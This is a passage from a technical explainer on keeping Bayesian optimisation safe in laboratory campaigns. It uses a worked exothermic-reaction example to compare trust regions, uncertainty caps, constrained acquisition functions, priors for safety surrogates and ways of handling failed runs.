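With a lengthscale of 80 °C, every rule fails except the one that measures distance in degrees.

### Less weight on uncertainty

The simplest change is to lower the multiplier $\beta$ in the score $\mu(x) + \beta\,\sigma(x)$. This helps with a lengthscale of 20 °C but not with the longer ones, where the fitted curve itself peaks at unsafe temperatures.

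Removing the reward for exploration entirely can also stop the search short of the optimum. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (Del Rio Chanona, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2020) studied plants whose operators repeatedly adjust the settings using a process model and fresh measurements. In a two-input example, the algorithm could fail to reach the optimum when guided by the predicted cost alone, but reached it reliably with expected improvement or a confidence bound. The algorithm also limited the length of each step, which suggests keeping some exploration but restricting where it happens.

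### A pessimistic bound on yield

A pessimistic rule subtracts the standard deviation:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \, \bigl[\mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x)\bigr].$$

With a lengthscale of 20 °C and $\beta = 2$, the highest score is at 80 °C, where the laboratory has already measured a 60% yield and the standard deviation is zero. One degree hotter, the predicted yield is about 0.8 points higher, but the standard deviation rises by about 0.5 points and the rule subtracts twice that, so the score is lower. The optimiser therefore proposes 80 °C again. Without measurement noise, repeating the experiment adds no information, so the optimiser keeps proposing 80 °C.

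The rule moves away from 80 °C only if $\beta$ is below about 1.6. At $\beta = 1$, it proposes 83 °C, a small but useful step.

With a longer lengthscale, the same rule allows larger steps. If the lengthscale is 80 °C, the surrogate predicts a steep rise in yield with so little uncertainty that subtracting two standard deviations still leaves the best score at about 133 °C, where the mixture would overheat by more than 100 K. The rule also guards only against a disappointing yield, and a reaction can overheat even when its yield is excellent and predictable. A pessimistic score is more useful at the end of a campaign, when the laboratory chooses a recipe to adopt and wants to avoid one whose yield the surrogate has overestimated.

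### A cap on the standard deviation

Another approach keeps the optimistic score but only lets the optimiser propose conditions where the surrogate is fairly certain. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske (2020), in *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search*, developed this method for tuning robots. The next run must satisfy

$$\sigma(x) \le \gamma\,s,$$

where $s$ is the signal standard deviation and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian optimisation. The permitted region grows with every run, because each result lowers the uncertainty around it.

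For a single noise-free run and a squared-exponential kernel, the region is a ball around the run with radius

$$r_0 = \ell\,\sqrt{-\ln(1-\gamma^2)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the radius is 0.54 lengthscales. The cap therefore limits distance in lengthscales, so doubling the lengthscale doubles the permitted step. In the running example, this value of $\gamma$ gives a cap of 7.5 points. The optimiser may go up to 93 °C if the lengthscale is 20 °C and 111 °C if it is 40 °C. If the lengthscale is 80 °C, the stated uncertainty is below the cap everywhere, so the cap excludes nothing.

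This failure is likely in practice, because maximum likelihood can make a lengthscale infinite when early results are flat. The boundary proposals that Hvarfner and colleagues describe have low stated uncertainty for the same reason, so a cap would not exclude them. Because the formula compares $\sigma(x)$ with $s$, underestimating the signal standard deviation makes no difference when there is no noise, but overestimating the lengthscale does. A laboratory that uses a cap should calculate it with the shortest plausible lengthscale and keep that value fixed during the campaign.

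Even with a lengthscale of 20 °C, the cap only delays the problem, because after a run at 93 °C it permits temperatures up to at least 103 °C.

Fröhlich and colleagues also give a worst-case estimate. If the response changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a run at distance $d$ from a tested one can be worse by at most $L\,d$. They suggest estimating $L$ from the steepest slope of the posterior mean, but warn that the estimate may be too low. In the example, the steepest slope is 1.1 points per degree, so a run at 93 °C should yield at least 46%. This bound would fail if decomposition began suddenly, and it covers only the yield, not the heat.

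The experiments measured caution by the average performance of all trials during the search, since a reckless search includes many poor trials. In one simulation, a robot arm learned to throw a basketball into a hoop by adjusting 112 parameters, starting from a reasonable throw. The capped search was the only method whose average improved steadily at every setting of its exploration parameter, though its final throws were slightly worse than those of TuRBO, the method described next. On three other simulated control tasks, the capped search had the best average. Its final results were similar to those of the other methods on two of these tasks, but very noisy measurements slowed it on the third. These results support the claim that the capped search explores more gently, but they do not measure safety, because a low score in these tasks need not mean damage.

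The benefit also depends on a good starting point. When Fröhlich and colleagues started searches close to the optimum of artificial functions, the cap made no significant difference with two inputs. With five inputs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation took about 100 evaluations to concentrate on the right area, while the capped search headed there from the start.

### Trust regions

A trust region limits the search to a neighbourhood of the best result so far and changes size as the campaign goes on. The best-known version is TuRBO, which Eriksson, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization*, designed for problems with many inputs and hundreds or thousands of evaluations. After rescaling every input to run from 0 to 1, it updates the region's side length as follows:

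- Start with a side length of 0.8.
- After three improvements in a row, double the side length, up to 1.6.
- After a run of failures as long as the number of inputs, halve it. (With several experiments per round, fewer failing rounds are enough.)
- If the side length falls below 1/128, discard the region and its surrogate and start a new region at the original size.

These defaults are not cautious. In the running example, a side length of 0.8 is 80 °C, so the region around the run at 80 °C extends from 40 to 120 °C and includes the unsafe proposal at 106 °C. After three improvements, the region covers the whole design space. A run counts as an improvement if its yield is higher, no matter how much the mixture overheated.

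TuRBO can also make the region too wide for some inputs, because it stretches each side in proportion to that input's lengthscale while keeping the total volume fixed. Suppose yield depends on temperature and time, and the temperature lengthscale is four times the time lengthscale. The region then starts with a side of 0.4 for time and 1.6 for temperature, which permits every temperature. An input that barely affects yield may still affect heat strongly, so a laboratory should set the sides in physical units.

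The restart rule is also a risk, because the new region need not lie near conditions that have proved harmless. With four inputs and one experiment at a time, a restart takes 28 consecutive failures, so a short campaign may never reach one. A longer campaign should stop at that point instead of restarting. Restarting also wastes data. *Large-Scale Bayesian Optimisation Using Uncertainty-Calibrated Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Trust Regions* (2026) criticises TuRBO for losing data efficiency when it discards the old surrogate.

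Process engineers resize the region according to the surrogate's accuracy. Del Rio Chanona and colleagues compute the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{actual improvement}}{\text{predicted improvement}}.$$

If $\rho$ exceeds 0.8 and the step reached the region's boundary, the radius grows by 20%. If $\rho$ is below 0.2, the radius shrinks by 20% and the plant returns to its previous settings. The plant also returns to them if a run breaks a limit that the engineers declared strict. This happens only after the limit is broken, so the violation must be one that can be tolerated for that run.

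This rule can make the running example worse. Suppose the radius is 10 °C and the run at 90 °C yields 66%. The surrogate predicted an improvement of 4.2 points over the 60% yield at 80 °C, and the actual improvement was 6 points, so $\rho$ is 1.4 and the radius grows to 12 °C. The next proposal is 102 °C, where the mixture overheats by 27 K. The region grew because the yield was at least as good as predicted, but yield is not evidence of how much the mixture will overheat.

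*Safe model-based design of experiments using Gaussian processes* (2020) gives each constraint its own trust region. After each run, the method enlarges a constraint's region if the squared relative error of its prediction is small and shrinks the region if the error is large. The next experiment must lie inside all of the regions. The step length therefore depends on how well the surrogate predicts the hazard, but the method requires measuring and modelling the constrained quantity.

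### What trust regions do to violations and progress

*Safe Real-Time Optimization using Multi-Fidelity Gaussian Processes* (Petsagkourakis, Chachuat and del Rio-Chanona, 2021) provides the most direct test of a trust region's effect on violations. The study simulated a bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. The optimiser chose the light intensity and nitrate feed for each of six successive stages, 12 settings in all. It had to keep the nitrate concentration and the ratio of pigment to biomass within limits, and it started with 13 runs that did so.

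| Version | Violations | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Trust region, pessimistic constraints, process model | Fewest | Fast |
| Same, without the trust region | Frequent and large | High output very early |
| Same, but constraints met only on average | More than the full version | Slowed by frequent returns to earlier settings |
| Same, without the process model | Far fewer than the two versions above | Much slower |

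Petsagkourakis and colleagues attribute the violations that occurred without a trust region to overconfident surrogates. Part of the early gain was probably illusory because, as they point out, output can be higher where the constraints are broken. They plot the violations but give no totals, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Every version had a surrogate for the constraints, so the comparison shows that a trust region makes a constraint model more reliable, but not that it can replace one.

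The comparison also shows that restraint need not slow a search down, because the plant loses time when it has to back out of a violation. Hvarfner and colleagues found something similar on a standard test function with six inputs. A conventional prior that favours short lengthscales kept nearly every proposal close to an earlier run, while their own prior allowed longer steps, but the final results were almost the same.

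Their other comparisons weaken the argument that trust regions speed up a search. On four control tasks with 12 to 32 inputs, ordinary Bayesian optimisation with their rescaled lengthscale prior matched or beat TuRBO. A laboratory with a few inputs should therefore use a trust region to keep experiments close to tested conditions, rather than for speed, and should make it much smaller than TuRBO's default.

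With more than one input, the region's shape affects how cautious the search is. A box lets the optimiser raise temperature, concentration and time by the full amount in one experiment. A ball, which Petsagkourakis and colleagues use, limits the combined change, so if all three rescaled inputs move equally, each can move by only 58% of the radius.

### Scoring a neighbourhood

A robust objective scores how well a recipe performs when the actual settings differ slightly from the planned ones. One version takes the worst case over errors $\xi$ up to a size $\delta$, and another averages over likely errors:

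$$\max_x \min_{|\xi|\le\delta} \mu(x+\xi) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_x \, \mathbb{E}_\xi\bigl[\mu(x+\xi) - \beta\,\sigma(x+\xi)\bigr].$$

The dashboard built by Stricker and colleagues uses a score of the second kind, which it estimates by simulating random errors in the settings.

Robust scores avoid narrow peaks, where a small error in the temperature would ruin the yield. They may also steer the search away from a cliff in the yield, but only if the surrogate predicts the cliff. However, a recipe whose yield tolerates temperature errors can still overheat. In the running example, with a lengthscale of 20 °C, the greedy rule proposes 91 °C. The worst-case version with errors of up to 10 °C proposes 92 °C, because the predicted yield falls more steeply on the cold side of its peak. If the thermostat then ran 10 °C too hot, the mixture would be at 102 °C, which is beyond the safe limit.

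The averaged version is more cautious. With $\beta = 2$ and all errors up to 10 °C equally likely, it proposes 83 °C. It does not stall at 80 °C as the plain pessimistic rule does, because averaging over the neighbourhood removes most of the advantage of a condition the laboratory has already tested.

Robust methods improve safety more when they cover the constraints as well. Stricker and colleagues cite ARRTOC, a method by Ahmed and colleagues that looks for plant settings that stay good and permissible when the control system misses its targets. In simulated case studies, including a bioreactor and an evaporator, it raised realised profit by up to 50% and substantially reduced violations compared with a conventional optimiser. Profit and safety improved together because a conventional optimum often lies on a limit, where even a small disturbance can cause a violation. However, ARRTOC protects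 against errors in carrying out a plan, not errors in the model, which are also a risk in a first experiment in an untested region.

### When distance is a good enough guide to danger

Suppose the laboratory uses the optimistic rule within 10 °C of the best run, keeps the lengthscale at 20 °C and moves the region after each improvement. If yields keep rising, with 66% at 90 °C and 70% at 100 °C, the campaign goes as follows:

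| Step | Proposal | Overheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 °C | 16 K |
| 2 | 100 °C | 25 K, at the limit |
| 3 | 110 °C | 40 K, unsafe |

Every step is the same length, and each proposal is only half a lengthscale from a tested condition. The region limits how far the search moves in one experiment but not in total. At the outset it also excludes 40 °C, which is 20 °C from the nearest run and would overheat by only 1.6 K. Nearby conditions can be dangerous and distant ones harmless, so distance from the data is only a rough proxy for danger.

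Short steps do help if someone measures the hazard after every run and can stop in time. In this reaction, a step of 10 °C multiplies the overheating by 1.6. A run that overheats by less than 15 K can therefore be followed by another 10 °C step without reaching 25 K, but the run at 90 °C overheats by 16 K, which is a reason to stop or take smaller steps. This method requires knowing how quickly the hazard grows, and it fails if a decomposition reaction starts between 90 and 100 °C.

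Keeping the search close to tested conditions is reasonable as the only precaution when a failure would do little harm, such as spoiling a sample or blocking a filter, and the hazard increases only slightly with each step. Tuning the colour of a dye mixture or the purity of a crystallisation would usually meet both conditions. This precaution is not enough when one bad run could injure someone or destroy equipment, or when ignition, decomposition or a sudden release of gas is possible. Stenger and colleagues therefore treat local search and safe optimisation as separate methods, and Fröhlich and colleagues likewise distinguish their cautious search from a safe one.

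For a hazardous reaction, a trust region is still useful inside limits taken from calorimetry, because it gives the staff several milder runs to notice a problem. The region need not be symmetrical. In a batch like the running example, where all the reactants are in the vessel from the start, the laboratory could allow steps of 20 °C colder but only 5 °C hotter. The search would then need at least four runs instead of two to get from 80 °C to 100 °C, and the staff could compare the overheating with the limit after each run.

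## Learning an unknown safety constraint from the experiments

If staff measure the overheating after every run to check it against its limit, an optimiser could use those measurements too. Constrained Bayesian optimisation fits a second surrogate to the safety measurements and lowers the score of any condition where that surrogate predicts a violation. The optimiser then accounts for the hazard only as well as the second surrogate predicts it, and that surrogate, like the first, has to extrapolate.

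### A second surrogate for the hazard

Each round of the method has five steps.

1. After every run, record the yield and the measured safety quantity $g$, such as the overheating.
2. Fit one GP to the yields and another to the safety measurements. The second gives a posterior mean $\mu_g(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g(x)$ at every untested condition.
3. Calculate the probability of feasibility, which is the probability that $g$ stays within its limit:

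$$\mathrm{PF}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g_{\max} - \mu_g(x)}{\sigma_g(x)}\right).$$

4. Multiply the expected improvement in yield by this probability:

$$\mathrm{EIC}(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\,\mathrm{PF}(x).$$

5. Run the experiment with the highest product.

*Bayesian Optimization with Inequality Constraints* (Gardner, Kusner and colleagues, 2014) derives the product $\mathrm{PF}(x)\,\mathrm{EI}(x)$ by counting any run that breaks the limit as zero improvement. The improvement is then $\Delta(x)\,I(x)$, where $I(x)$ is the ordinary improvement and $\Delta(x)$ is 1 if the run stays within the limit and 0 otherwise. If the two surrogates' errors are independent, the average of $\Delta(x)\,I(x)$ is the average of $\Delta(x)$, which is $\mathrm{PF}(x)$, times the average of $I(x)$, which is $\mathrm{EI}(x)$. Improvement must be measured against the best result so far that is within the limit.

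The independence assumption is doubtful for an exothermic reaction. If the reaction runs faster than predicted, both the yield and the overheating will probably be higher than predicted. Large improvements then tend to coincide with violations, so the product overstates the value of a hot condition.

In a simulation with two inputs, the method of Gardner and colleagues found the best permitted point, while an ordinary optimiser found a better value in the forbidden region. The constrained search still made 14 of its 30 evaluations outside the limit, compared with 22 for random sampling. Most of the 14 were close to the best permitted point or to the forbidden optimum. Gardner and colleagues consider such evaluations useful because each one adds data to the constraint surrogate about where the boundary lies.

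### Weighting is not a minimum requirement

Multiplying the expected improvement by the probability of being safe lets a large expected gain compensate for a high risk. Suppose condition A has an expected improvement of 1 point and a 99% chance of being safe, and condition B has an expected improvement of 4 points and a 40% chance. The products are 0.99 and 1.6, so the optimiser runs B, which has a 60% chance of breaking the limit.

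The alternative is to require a minimum probability of every proposal:

$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_x \, \mathrm{EI}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{PF}(x) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, condition B is excluded however high its yield. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend the weighted score when a violation is undesirable but not critical, and the minimum requirement when a failed experiment is expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from.

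A method's stated minimum probability does not always apply to every run. In *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014) ask the user for a confidence level, such as 95%, but only the final answer has to meet it. The search chooses experiments by the weighted score. If no condition meets the required confidence, the search ignores the yield and runs the condition most likely to be feasible, whatever that probability is.

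Risk accumulates over a series of runs even when each run must meet a safety requirement. If ten proposals each independently have exactly a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that all ten are safe is about 60%. With several constraints, the laboratory should also say whether the 95% applies to each one or to all of them together. If a run has a 95% chance of satisfying each of three independent constraints, its chance of satisfying all three is about 86%.

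All of these figures assume that the stated probabilities are correct, and the running example shows how badly wrong they can be.

### The constraint surrogate extrapolates too

Suppose the laboratory follows common practice and sets the prior mean of the constraint surrogate to 7 K, the average of the two measurements (4 and 10 K). With a lengthscale of 20 °C and a signal standard deviation of 5 K, the posterior mean is

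$$\mu_g(T) = 7 + \frac{3}{1-r}\,\bigl[\rho_{80}(T) - \rho_{60}(T)\bigr],$$

with the correlations defined as for the yield. At 106 °C, where the upper confidence bound proposed its unsafe run, the predicted overheating is 9.7 K with a standard deviation of 4.4 K. The limit of 25 K is 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction, so the probability of feasibility is 99.98%. In truth, the mixture would overheat by 33 K.

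The probability stays at or above 99.97% at every temperature in the design space. It rises back to 99.98% at 140 °C, where the true overheating is 156 K. Multiplying by this probability or requiring it to be at least 95% therefore has no practical effect on the proposals, and the next experiment is still at 106 °C despite the added safety constraint.

A longer lengthscale does not solve the problem. With a lengthscale of 40 °C, expected improvement proposes an experiment at 111 °C. The constraint surrogate predicts 14.6 K of overheating there and a 99.998% chance that the experiment is safe, but the true overheating is 41 K.

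The false confidence comes mostly from the prior. Far from every run, the probability of feasibility returns to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g_{\max} - m_g}{s_g}\right),$$

where $m_g$ and $s_g$ are the prior mean and signal standard deviation of the constraint surrogate. With 7 K and 5 K, this is 99.98%. A reviewer can calculate this number before the first proposal, and it is the probability of safety that the model assigns to conditions it knows nothing about. A cautious start makes it worse. If all the starting runs are well within the limit, so is their average, and the surrogate treats every distant condition as safe.

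Measuring a violation corrects the surrogate only near the measured temperature. Suppose the laboratory runs the reaction at 106 °C, measures 33 K and adds this result without changing the kernel or the prior mean. The surrogate then predicts 14 K at 140 °C and gives that temperature a 99% chance of being safe. Refitting the signal standard deviation lowers that chance to about 76%, which is still far too high because the reaction would overheat by 156 K.

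### Choosing the prior mean of a safety quantity

A low prior mean was the cautious choice for the yield surrogate, but for a quantity with an upper safety limit, a high one is more cautious. If the laboratory sets the prior mean to 30 K, which is above the limit, the model predicts that an untested condition is probably unsafe until nearby runs show otherwise. The laboratory must also raise the signal standard deviation, because results of 4 and 10 K would otherwise be implausibly low under this prior. Maximum likelihood gives a signal standard deviation of about 19 K, compared with about 5 K for the earlier prior mean of 7 K.

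With these settings, the surrogate predicts 25.6 K of overheating at 106 °C and a 49% chance of being safe. Requiring a 95% chance of safety now stops the search near 88 °C, where the true overheating is 14 K. After a run there, the same requirement would permit up to about 97 °C, where the true overheating is 22 K. Each result extends the permitted range, and the first two steps stay within the limit.

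With the same surrogate, multiplying expected improvement by the probability of feasibility gives a less strict rule. This weighted score is highest just under 90 °C, where the chance of being safe is about 88%. The two rules propose nearly the same temperature here, but the one proposed by the weighted score is more than twice as likely to be unsafe.

Another approach is to model the logarithm of the overheating. Gelbart and colleagues do this for the running time of a program, because a GP on the original scale gives some probability to negative times. Overheating that grows by a constant factor with each temperature step also becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. However, with a constant prior mean, the prediction far from the data still returns to the average of the logarithms, which corresponds to 6.3 K in the example. With a signal standard deviation of 0.75 in natural logarithms,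 a factor of about 2, the surrogate predicts 9.6 K at 106 °C, almost the same as before.

The logarithm does widen the upper tail, so the chance of being safe at 106 °C falls to 93%. A 95% requirement therefore excludes that temperature, but it excludes only the range from about 96 to 119 °C. Beyond 119 °C the prediction has returned far enough towards the average for the probability to exceed 95% again. The constraint therefore makes the upper confidence bound's proposal more dangerous by moving it to 119 °C, where the mixture would overheat by 60 K.

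A linear trend on the logarithmic scale removes this problem, because the prediction returns to the trend instead of to an average. The line through the two results predicts 33 K at 106 °C. If a GP with a signal standard deviation of 0.3 (a factor of 1.35) models deviations from the line, the chance that 106 °C is safe is 15%. Requiring a 95% chance of safety stops the search near 94 °C.

| Prior for the overheating | Prediction at 106 °C | Chance of being safe at 106 °C | Chance of being safe at 140 °C | Proposal with a 95% requirement |
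|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 7 K | 9.7 K | 99.98% | 99.98% | 106 °C |
| Constant on a log scale, 6.3 K | 9.6 K | 93% | 97% | 119 °C |
| Constant, 30 K | 25.6 K | 49% | 40% | 88 °C |
| Linear trend on a log scale | 33 K | 15% | 0% | 94 °C |
| True value | 33 K | unsafe | unsafe | |

(All rows use a lengthscale of 20 °C and the upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 2.)

The trend predicts the true value exactly because the invented reaction is exactly exponential. A real reaction would probably be only close to exponential, since reaction rates rise roughly exponentially with temperature over a limited range. The slope also depends on two measurements. If the measured overheating at 80 °C had been 9 K instead of 10 K, the trend would predict 26 K at 106 °C instead of 33 K. The chemist also has to choose the signal standard deviation of 0.3 by judgement, because both results lie exactly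 on the line and maximum likelihood would set it to zero.

Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a real case in which a physical trend extrapolated well. Kobayashi and colleagues grew semiconductor films, using a linear relation between gas flows and film composition as the prior mean and a GP for deviations from it. Their six starting films had wavelengths of 1,120 to 1,163 nm, all below the target of 1,180 ± 10 nm, and the first film the optimiser proposed reached 1,175 nm. This was a modest step beyond the data in a well-understood system, and missing the target would only have wasted a film.

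The high constant prior mean requires less chemical knowledge, but it is the same at every temperature. At 40 °C, where the mixture would overheat by 1.6 K, it gives only a 74% chance of being safe, so a 95% requirement excludes a harmless condition. The trend correctly treats 40 °C as safe. A laboratory with a sound physical reason for a trend should use it, and one without such a reason should set the constant above the limit. Neither prior can predict a decomposition that shows no sign in the early runs, so the laboratory still has to set limits from calorimetry first.

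### Outcomes that only pass or fail

Some constraints give no number. A film peels off or stays attached, a synthesis works or does not. The optimiser then needs a classifier, a model that predicts the probability of passing. A GP classifier assumes a hidden function $h(x)$ and a probability of passing of $\Phi(h(x))$. Averaging over the uncertainty in $h$ gives

$$P(\text{pass at } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_h(x)}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_h^2(x)}}\right),$$

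where $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of the hidden function after fitting. The software has to approximate these because passes and failures do not follow a normal distribution. The result takes the place of $\mathrm{PF}(x)$ in either the weighted score or the minimum requirement.

A pass contains much less information than a measurement. In the running example, both starting runs pass, and the classifier cannot use the rise from 4 to 10 K that would alert a chemist. A laboratory that can measure the hazard should therefore model the measurement rather than convert it to a pass or fail. The classifier also returns to its prior far from the data. If the prior mean of the hidden function is zero, the classifier predicts a 50% chance of passing for every distant condition.

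*Anubis* (Hickman, Tom et al., 2025) compares ways of using such a classifier in chemistry and materials science. Besides the weighted score and the minimum requirement, it tests a rule that gives feasibility more influence as the share of failed runs grows. In the weighted score, the probability is capped at 50%, so the optimiser treats a condition with a 51% chance of passing as favourably as one with a 99% chance. The paper finds that the cap stops the search from getting trapped where success is nearly certain. With a prior of 50%, the cap also means that a completely unknown condition receives no penalty. This suits the problems the paper addresses, since it explicitly assumes that violations are inconvenient rather than catastrophic.

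The boundaries predicted by GP classifiers also tend to be too smooth. In *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024) replace these classifiers with an ensemble of neural networks, which traced complicated boundaries more reliably in their tests. Their optimiser, BE-CBO, then searches only where the predicted probability of satisfying the constraint is intermediate, a band that covers both sides of the predicted boundary. They chose this strategy because the optimum lay on the boundary in all the real-world benchmarks they examined. An aircraft wing, for instance, is lightest just before it becomes too weak. Similarly, if a reaction's yield rises with temperature up to the point of runaway, the best yield is at that point, and BE-CBO would run experiments on both sides of it.

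A classifier can extrapolate well if it is trained on enough failures. In *Constrained Bayesian Optimization for Automatic Chemical Design*, Griffiths and Hernández-Lobato (2017) used a neural network that translates molecules into lists of 56 numbers and back. An optimiser searches the space of these lists for a molecule with good predicted properties, and the network decodes the result, but the output was often not a valid molecule. To find out why, they took lists belonging to known molecules, added random changes of about 1%, 10% or 50%, and decoded each list 500 times. The share of valid molecules fell with distance from the training data, and it was lowest for lists that the optimiser had proposed. Far from the data, the network often produced methane, probably because methane is written as the single letter C, the most common character in the notation.

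They then trained a classifier to predict whether a list would decode properly, and multiplied expected improvement by the classifier's output. They counted a list as decoding properly if more than 20% of attempts gave a valid molecule at least five characters long.

| Measure | Ordinary search | Search with the learned constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that decoded properly | under 5% | over 80% |
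| Average score of new molecules, first objective | 36th percentile | 92nd percentile |
| Second objective | 14th percentile | 72nd percentile |
| Third objective | 11th percentile | 79th percentile |

(The percentiles compare the new molecules with the training data.)

The number of different new molecules rose only slightly, because the constrained search often decoded the same molecule repeatedly. The improvement in quality is more convincing and held for all three objectives.

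The classifier learned from 117,440 good lists and as many bad ones, with the bad ones drawn from across the whole search space. Producing a failure took only computing time, so the classifier had data almost everywhere the optimiser might go. A reactor campaign starts with a few runs, perhaps none of them a failure. Some of the failure classifiers in *WingBench* were less successful, doing no better than guessing on the optimisers' own proposals. The molecule study shows that a learned constraint can keep an optimiser away from untested regions, but it does not show that a dozen experiments are enough to learn one.

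### Runs that return no yield

A failed run often has no yield to report, because the product decomposed or the safety system quenched the reaction. If the laboratory deletes the run from the data, the optimiser proposes the same experiment again. It also does this if a proposal is rejected and nothing is added to the data.

In Hickman and colleagues' comparison, 63 to 94% of the optimiser's runs on the four continuous test problems failed when it ignored failures, compared with 28 to 56% for random choice. The optimiser got stuck in forbidden regions and repeatedly proposed the same conditions.

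The simplest remedy, floor padding, replaces a missing result with the worst valid result so far. It needs no classifier and no arbitrary penalty. Wakabayashi and Otsuka report that it guided the growth of films of the metallic oxide SrRuO₃, which reached the highest transport quality reported for films of that kind in 35 runs. A very large penalty works less well. Gelbart and colleagues found that recording violations as the worst possible value performed much worse than a separate constraint model, because a GP has difficulty fitting the sudden jumps.

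*Failure-Aware Gaussian Process Optimization with Regret Bounds*, by Iwazaki, Takeno and colleagues, fits the surrogate only to successful runs and forbids a neighbourhood around every failure, instead of modelling the failures. The optimiser picks the point with the highest upper confidence bound outside these neighbourhoods, which shrink as the campaign continues. If they cover the whole design space, the method halves them until some of it is free. Iwazaki and colleagues argue that a real failure can have several unknown causes, which a single smooth hidden function may represent poorly. They prove that the search converges on the optimum if there is some permitted space all around it, and that the number of successful runs grows in proportion to the total. Because the optimum may lie in a small permitted region between two failures, the proof requires the neighbourhoods to shrink, so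 the optimiser has to test ever closer to conditions that have already failed.

All three treatments give unsafe results in the running example. Suppose the laboratory runs the proposed experiment at 106 °C, the quench system stops it, and there is no yield. The table shows the upper confidence bound's next proposal, with a lengthscale of 20 °C and an unchanged prior mean.

| Treatment of the failed run | Next proposal | True overheating |
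|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 106 °C | 33 K |
| Record the worst yield so far, 40% | 140 °C | 156 K |
| Exclude everything within 10 °C of it | 116 °C | 52 K |
| Exclude everything above 96 °C | 96 °C | 21 K |

Floor padding lowers the predicted yield around 106 °C, which leaves the untested hot end as the most attractive condition. Excluding a symmetrical neighbourhood also leaves the hotter side open, where uncertainty is larger than on the cold side. Only the method in the last row uses the fact that this reaction releases heat faster at higher temperatures. A laboratory that knows which direction a hazard grows in should exclude everything beyond the failure in that direction, with a margin. The margin is needed because excluding only temperatures of 106 °C and above would lead the optimiser to propose 105 °C.

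A quench at 20 K also gives the constraint surrogate a lower bound on the overheating, which statisticians call a censored measurement. The surrogate should be fitted using the probability that $g$ is at least 20 K, rather than treating 20 K as the measured value of $g$.

The prior mean matters here too. A value of 20 K is so unlikely under the constant prior of 7 K that the surrogate places most of the remaining probability just above it. Even after the quench, the surrogate gives a 98% chance that the run at 106 °C would have stayed below 25 K. With the prior mean of 30 K and the larger signal standard deviation, the chance is 19%.

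Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that when a result is missing because of a measurement or equipment fault, it may call for another measurement. If a detector fails during a harmless run at 70 °C and the laboratory enters a poor yield, the optimiser will avoid a good region. The record should therefore give the cause of each failure, and only failures that the conditions caused should enter the constraint model.

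### How many violations the search needs

In the Anubis comparison, Hickman and colleagues ran 100 searches with each strategy on each problem, and each search had 100 experiments. The table shows the average percentage of experiments that failed on the four continuous problems, each with two inputs.

| Strategy | Branin | Dejong | Styblinski–Tang | Hyper-ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28 | 45 | 56 | 45 |
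| Ignore failures | 83 | 93 | 94 | 63 |
| Record the worst result so far | 3 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Weight by the capped probability | 11 | 50 | 15 | 6 |
| Require at least 20% | 25 | 84 | 50 | 9 |
| Require at least 50% | 9 | 50 | 14 | 9 |
| Require at least 80% | 8 | 16 | 10 | 7 |

Floor padding had the fewest failures on three of the four problems, but it found good conditions more slowly than most of the classifier methods. Its artificial poor results also lower the predictions at good conditions near the boundary. Requiring at least 80% kept failures low and was the fastest strategy on one problem, so greater caution did not always slow the search. Hickman and colleagues still recommend moderate settings for general use, such as a 50% requirement.

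Their two chemistry problems were harder. One was a search through 1,276 possible perovskites, crystalline materials for solar cells, of which only 111 were stable and seven had all the desired properties. With a 50% requirement, the search explored 4.1% of the candidates on average before finding one of the seven, and 75% of its proposals were unstable. When it ignored failures, it explored 8.9%, and 87% of its proposals were unstable. Hickman and colleagues report that the requirement avoided about 180 failed experiments, but calculating from these averages gives about 60, with roughly 39 failures instead of 99.

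The other problem involved 270 possible inhibitors of an enzyme linked to leukaemia. Chemists had attempted 96 of them and succeeded with 71, and a machine-learning model predicted the outcomes for the rest. The search that ignored failures found the best molecule after exploring 7.6% of the candidates. Searches with a 50% and an 80% requirement had to explore 10.9% and 16.2%, although the stricter requirement did reduce the share of failures from 33% to 20%. When most conditions are feasible, a learned constraint can therefore increase the number of experiments needed.

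A constrained search can also violate its limit more often than random sampling does. Gardner and colleagues tuned an approximate search algorithm for speed, subject to an accuracy constraint, on eight data sets. Depending on the data set, 54 to 97% of the settings their method tried violated the constraint. This share was higher than for random sampling on six data sets, equal on one and lower on one. On every data set, their method still found faster permitted settings on average than random sampling did, because the fastest permitted settings lie on the constraint boundary and the method concentrated its trials there.

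These figures come from problems where a failure does little harm, so there is good reason to cross the boundary. A strict requirement and a cautious prior reduce violations, but nothing in the method prevents them if the constraint surrogate is wrong. Methods that aim to keep every run within the limit need further assumptions about how fast the hazard can change.

Sometimes the laboratory can learn where the boundary lies without putting the vessel at risk. The method of Gelbart and colleagues allows separate measurements of the objective and the constraint. Their optimiser first picks a condition by the weighted score, then chooses the measurement there that should reveal the most about where the optimum lies, relative to the resources it requires. Choosing each measurement by its own expected improvement would fail, because neither result alone can show that an unexplored condition is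 both good and permitted. On a standard test function, the optimiser used 33 evaluations for the objective and 17 for the constraint.

For a reaction, the separate constraint measurement could be a calorimeter test on a few milligrams, from which an engineer calculates how much the full vessel would overheat. A test at 120 °C would show that the vessel would exceed its limit, giving the constraint surrogate an unsafe result before anyone had run the reaction in the vessel at that temperature.

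## Admitting only experiments that can be certified as safe

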